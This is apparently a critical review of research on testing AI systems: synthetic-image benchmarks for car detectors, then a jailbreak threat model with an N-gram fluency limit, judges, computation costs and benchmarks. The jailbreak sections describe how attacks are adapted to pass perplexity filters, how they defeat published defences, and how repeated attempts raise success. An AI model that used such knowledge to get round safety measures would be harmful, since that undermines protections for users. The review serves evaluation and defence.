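For the main test they generated 1,200 scenes with two cars close together, varying type, colour, position, angle, size and background. Each scene has nine images from different seeds, so that a failure has to persist through accidental details to count. They summarise the results in the Mean Median Score (MMS), where lower is better:

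MMS = average over γ of (1 − median over the nine images of *p*)

Here *p* is the highest probability of "car" that the detector gives to any box overlapping the true one by at least γ, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a detector gives 0.9 in five of nine images and misses the car in the other four, the median is 0.9 and the scene scores 0.1. If it misses the car in five of the nine, the scene scores 1.

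The table compares this score (at γ = 0.5, as a percentage) with the standard score on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It also gives the average error rate over all SCROD pictures with plain backgrounds, for the detectors tested on them.

| Detector | COCO score (higher is better) | SCROD error rate | BEV2EGO MMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 27% | 11.2 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | | 17.6 |
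| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 7% | 31.5 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | | 43.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 59% | 49.5 |

YOLOv5x6 was the best of the five detectors on COCO but only third on BEV2EGO. Boreiko and colleagues take this as a reason to test detectors on their weakest subgroups as well as on average. Sports cars were the hardest type for four of the five detectors. In one snowy scene, YOLOv5x6 labelled a partly hidden sports car "boat".

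The ranking deserves some caution because it depends on how one builds the scenes and counts the failures. YOLOv5x6 clearly beat Faster R-CNN in the SCROD test but clearly lost to it here. The MMS also uses each detector's confidence without adjusting it, so a detector that found every car but never gave more than 60% confidence would score at least 40.

### The synthetic-to-real objection

These images are generated, so a failure may be due to the generator. The rotation model has to fill in the sides of the car that the original photograph does not show. If it renders a misshapen coupe at −80°, the label "suitcase" reflects the flaw in the image.

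Boreiko and colleagues reply that the errors mostly affect one detector at a time, whereas a badly drawn car should cause errors in all of them. The suitcase case supports this, since Faster R-CNN made no mistakes on the same 16 pictures and another detector, RetinaNet, made four. However, the seeds in this test changed only the background. All 16 pictures contain the same generated car, so they amount to only one test of that car's shape.

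The average error rates only partly support the reply. YOLOv5x6 failed on 7% of the plain-background pictures, so the great majority must show recognisable cars. YOLOv5n failed on 59%, mostly on pictures that YOLOv5x6 got right. But small flaws in a generated picture may cause a weak detector to fail and not a strong one, so an error specific to one detector could still come from the generator. Boreiko and colleagues conclude from the averages that the detectors "can deal well with our synthetic images". This is fair for YOLOv5x6 but hard to accept for YOLOv5n, whose overall error rate is so high that a failure on one subgroup is little evidence about that subgroup. A matching set of real photographs would show how much of the 59% is due to the detector, but the study has none.

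The reply fails outright in at least one case. All five detectors missed a black sports car at −90° on a blue background in 83% to 98% of the pictures, and their most common wrong answers ranged from "airplane" to "giraffe". The most likely cause is the pictures themselves.

The 2024 paper offers better evidence. Boreiko and colleagues cut two cars out of real photographs and slid one in front of the other, which gave 600 frames on six backgrounds. They then ranked the detectors by how much hiding more of a car affected them, and compared this ranking with the one from the synthetic scenes. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, averaged 0.91 for five detectors. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five gives about the same value. With all ten detectors, the correlation dropped to 0.66. Boreiko and colleagues say that the findings still "translate well", which seems too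 strong a description of 0.66.

The comparison also covers only the effect of hiding cars seen from the side. It can't confirm that a particular colour or angle causes errors on a real road, and Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that no dataset of real scenes would allow such a check. Two further models, trained on real driving scenes, did well on the synthetic ones, scoring 8.6 and 14.7, which suggests that the synthetic scenes resemble real streets reasonably closely.

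Later work on synthetic tests is cautiously favourable. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, review evidence that simulated tests reproduce many of the trends seen in real ones, and they value being able to change one factor while holding the rest fixed. They add that the conclusions depend on how good the simulation is, and that researchers have studied synthetic data much less for testing than for training. Training results are a reason for caution. In *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025), traffic detectors trained only on simulated event-camera data, which records changes in brightness, did poorly on real recordings.

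Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* that even if rankings match perfectly, a model may give the same answer to a real scene and its synthetic copy for different reasons. They tested one steering model and two models that mark out the road and its lanes, using 96 real scenes and copies from ten diffusion generators. For each image, they computed a small change that shifts the model's output, much like a counterfactual, and used the places that changed as a map of the evidence behind the answer.

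If similar answers came from similar evidence, the answers should agree more when the maps are closer. On 60 further scenes, the rank correlations were between −0.07 and −0.02, which is practically no relation. Noise in the maps would also push the correlations towards zero, and Safaei and colleagues did not test detectors that draw boxes. Still, their method could be applied to BEV2EGO's cut-and-paste photographs and matching synthetic scenes to test whether a detector misses a half-hidden car for the same reason in both.

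## A threat model for comparing jailbreaks

Most attacks on image classifiers follow one shared rule, the norm ball. Jailbreaks had no such rule when Boreiko and colleagues set out to compare them. Some were strings no person would type, while others read like ordinary English. Some took a lot of computation to find and others almost none. Researchers also tested them against different defences. Nearly every attack did well in the setting its inventors had chosen, so success rates of 90% for one and 60% for another didn't show which was stronger.

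Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate (ASR) estimates an underlying quantity that the threat model defines. Two rates from different threat models therefore estimate different things, and their difference may mean nothing. This supports the view of Boreiko and colleagues that researchers should hold every attack to the same rules, and adapt each attack to those rules, before comparing results.

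In their threat model, the attacker has a single message in which to get a harmful and relevant answer to a request that the model should refuse. The model has a safe system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message that tells it to behave safely. The attacker's message must also pass a fluency limit. Alongside each success rate, Boreiko and colleagues report the amount of computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications. They do not cap computation, although the 2024 version, *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, treated it as a second limit.

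### N-gram perplexity

The fluency limit rests on counts of bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words). Boreiko and colleagues counted them in one trillion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. If C stands for a count, the probability that token *b* follows token *a* is roughly

P(*b* | *a*) = C(*ab*) / C(*a*)

If "New" occurs 1,000 times and "New York" 300 times, "York" has a probability of 0.3 after "New". A small correction gives a very low probability, instead of zero, to pairs that never occur.

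A window of eight tokens contains seven such pairs. Its perplexity is

PPL = [P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | *w*₂) × … × P(*w*₈ | *w*₇)]^(−1/7)

This is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the seven probabilities, so rarer pairs give a higher number. A message passes if no window in it exceeds 38,276, a threshold Boreiko and colleagues chose so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

If all seven pairs have a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If one of them drops to 1 in a billion, the perplexity rises only to 1,000, which passes easily. A single rare phrase should pass, because people do type unusual names and misspellings. Two such pairs give 10,000, which still passes, and three give 100,000, which doesn't. A window in which all seven pairs have a probability of 1 in a million has a perplexity of 1,000,000 and fails.

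This is a much weaker requirement than everyday fluency. A bigram model scores each token using only the one before it, so a sentence can be nonsense even if every neighbouring pair in it is common. The limit excludes text that is strange throughout, but allows a lot of text that is less strange.

### Results for five attacks

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models, using 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. The strongest attack had an average success rate of 0.89 in its original form and 0.82 after they adapted it to stay within the limit.

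So the limit reduces a well-adapted attack's success very little. Boreiko and colleagues stress that success rates against modern safety-trained models are lower than earlier papers had reported, but 0.82 is still very high. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they were more optimistic, reporting that even the best adapted attacks barely reached 40% against safety-tuned models and concluding that "current LLMs are less prone to attacks as it was believed before". The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2024 version capped computation and the 0.82 is an average over all ten models. Still, the later paper has largely superseded the 2024 conclusion.

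The other main result is that attacks that use optimisation to search for effective wording beat those designed to produce fluent text, even under a fluency limit. One would expect the limit to favour the fluent attacks, but its threshold is generous, which probably explains part of the result.

The 2025 finding that optimisation beats language models may apply only to the five attacks tested, and not to the two families of attack in general. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attacks that need only the model's answers, not its weights. The most successful one uses a language model to write the jailbreak and succeeded on 98.7% of HarmBench requests on average across five models. The paper tested no gradient-based attacks and used a different judge, so its results don't directly contradict the 2025 finding.

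Because the limit is based on simple counts, it also shows which pairs made a jailbreak unusual and where in Dolma those pairs occur. Boreiko and colleagues found that effective attacks use infrequent bigrams. Some never occur in Dolma, and others are rare overall but typical of one source, such as Reddit or computer code. This is useful to defenders because a company whose chatbot has no reason to handle code could, in principle, leave code out of the counts. Pairs that only programmers write would then be counted as unusual, as they are among the company's customers.

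### Perplexity measured by a language model

Boreiko and colleagues object to the usual measure of fluency, a language model's perplexity, because the score depends on which model computes it and nobody can trace it to particular phrases. They also adapted an attack to a perplexity filter and got the same success rate with more computation, so they warn that such filters can give a false sense of security.

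Later papers confirm this dependence on the model. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses each target model's own perplexity and sets the cut-off from 5,000 real user requests. The cut-offs range from 245 to 536 across models, and each rejects one in ten ordinary requests, whereas the N-gram limit was meant to reject one in a thousand. *One Leak Away* (2025) treats any perplexity below 150 as natural. Neither paper's cut-offs can be compared with 38,276, because a bigram model predicts text far worse than a neural network does and so gives much higher perplexities. They can't be compared with each other either, which is the problem Boreiko and colleagues wanted to solve.

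The claim of equal success has weaker support because it comes from only 50 requests to one model. At that sample size, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for a success rate near 90% and about 14 for one near 50%. The test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either filter.

Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, according to *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026). A model with seven billion parameters therefore needs some 4 trillion operations to read 300 tokens, while the bigram filter looks up 299 numbers in a table. The table is clearly better for a benchmark that has to check huge numbers of candidate texts. The choice is less clear for a company defending a chatbot, because using a language model as the filter also means more computation for the attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that increasing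 the computation an attack needs could protect a system as effectively as making attacks fail more often.

The warning about false security holds up best. As Ehghaghi and colleagues recount, Milad Nasr and co-authors showed in 2025 that adapted attacks got past twelve recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing those defences had reported almost no successful attacks. But this is a reason to adapt the attacks, whichever kind of perplexity one uses. A fluency rule also cannot catch jailbreaks that are already fluent. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of such attacks.

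### Judges and repeated attempts

Every success rate also depends on a judge, usually another language model, that decides whether an answer is harmful and relevant. Boreiko and colleagues compared automatic judges with human labels on 2,000 answers. A threat model that fixes the attacker's rules but lets researchers choose different judges would not make results comparable. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* with three small models and 50 requests. They scored attacks with a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model that followed written criteria.

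| | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation attacks | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion attacks | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Fictional-scenario attacks | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Unchanged requests, 100 tries each (one model) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation attacks rank first of eight by the phrase search and last by the written criteria. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers merely translated the request back into English, with neither a refusal nor any help. The classifier scores translation attacks much higher than the written criteria do and the other two much lower, so it is not consistently stricter or more lenient.

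The last row of the table involves no jailbreak at all. Nguyen and colleagues sent each request to one model 100 times in its original wording, and for half the requests the written criteria found at least one harmful answer. An informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

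With *p* at 1%, that is about 60% after 90 attempts. The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks looks excellent on a labelled test set, yet an attack that gets 90 tries has about a 60% chance of at least one false success. A comparison like the one on 2,000 answers measures agreement with humans on single answers. That agreement is necessary, but it doesn't show how far to trust a judge at the end of a long search.

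Judges have improved since. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 97.27% accuracy on its own human-labelled answers. If all the errors fell on the same side, they would still shift a success rate by 2.7 points, more than a third of the 7-point gap between 0.89 and 0.82.

### Other languages and longer conversations

The N-gram limit is neutral between language models, as Boreiko and colleagues intended, but it treats users differently depending on their language. The threshold passes 99.9% of ordinary text similar to Dolma, the source of the counts, yet the filter rejected 29.0% of German requests and 68.7% of Finnish ones. This is probably because Dolma is overwhelmingly English, so normal Finnish text looks as rare as gibberish. The limit still works for measuring English-language attacks, but a real product that used it as a filter would reject most Finnish requests. Fixing this would require separate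 counts, and presumably a separate threshold, for each language.

They also examined a stricter threshold, which restricts attackers more but blocks more ordinary users. Every threshold involves this tradeoff. The right one depends on who uses the system and how much damage a harmful answer would do, neither of which a benchmark can determine. A sensible way to use the proposal would be to report success at several thresholds instead of treating 38,276 as special.

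The restriction to one message is harder to relax. Real users hold conversations, and a request that fails in one message might succeed when spread over several harmless-looking ones, each of which could pass any fluency limit. Newer work has mostly kept the same restriction. *JailBound* (2026) covers 46 models from 13 families but only single text messages, and leaves conversations and tool-using agents for later. The ten models from the 2025 paper are also old by now, so the attack success rates on them are useful mainly as evidence about the attacks and the fluency limit, and are a poor guide to the models people use at the end of 2026.

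### Counting the cost of an attack

FLOPs have reappeared in later work as a common measure of effort, more visibly than the N-gram limit has. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot success against cumulative FLOPs to find how much computation an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate. For one family of models, going from half a billion to seven billion parameters raised that amount twentyfold for a gradient-based attack (from 20 to 400 trillion operations) but less than threefold for attacks that use ready-made templates (from 8 to 23 trillion). After ten steps, the template attacks succeeded 94% of the time on the largest model, compared with 99% on the smallest. Success rates alone would have hidden most of the difference in effort between the two kinds of attack.

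He and colleagues reject FLOPs as the main yardstick and count calls to the target model instead. Nobody outside the company knows how many operations a closed model performs, and a single total combines resources that an attacker can't exchange for one another. Someone with plenty of computing power may still lose an account after a few dozen suspicious messages. They name later papers in their objection, including one by Ehghaghi and colleagues, but it applies equally to the 2025 threat model.

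Which attack has the higher success rate can depend on the budget. On one model, an attack driven by a language model led repeated random sampling by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but after a hundred calls random sampling led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal on another model. A rewriting attack led a fictional-scenario attack by 64% to 32% under the original settings, but when both could produce at most five answers, the fictional-scenario attack led by 66% to 16%. That change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the limit on answers does not fully explain the reversal.

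FLOPs and calls to the target model each miss part of an attacker's effort. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that they count a ready-made jailbreak as zero FLOPs, however much work went into it, whereas counting calls at least registers its use. But a count of target calls would miss nearly all of the preparation if an attacker developed the jailbreak on a small open model before trying it on the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that this approach worked for 15% of requests. Reporting both units seems better than choosing one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, goes further, with measures that include the tokens used by every model involved, how much ordinary usefulness a defence preserves, and how closely the judge agrees with people.

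### Current benchmarks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has tried to set a standard for jailbreak testing. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests in eleven categories to eight open-weight systems, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and they call this 7.57-point increase the resilience gap.

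The three systems with at most 31 billion parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points, which, given the overall average, implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these systems may have refused because they recognised the form of a jailbreak, that they may have failed to understand the rewritten request, or that the judge may have mislabelled their answers. They also found that their automatic judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe.

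The 18.65% from Maple and colleagues is an average over eleven known attacks, including weak ones, while the 82% in the 2025 paper is the result for the single strongest attack after it was adapted to stay within the limit. The two studies also used different models and judges, so the lower figure does not show that models have become much safer. The average is closer to what a system faces from people who copy jailbreaks off the internet, and the maximum is closer to what it faces from a skilled attacker with plenty of time.

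The benchmarks also differ in what outsiders can check. Boreiko and colleagues' fluency rule is public, so anyone with the counts can check whether a message passes. Maple and colleagues withhold their prompts and attack procedures, partly to avoid spreading working jailbreaks and partly to stop developers from tuning their systems to the test. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can still inspect the material under controlled conditions.
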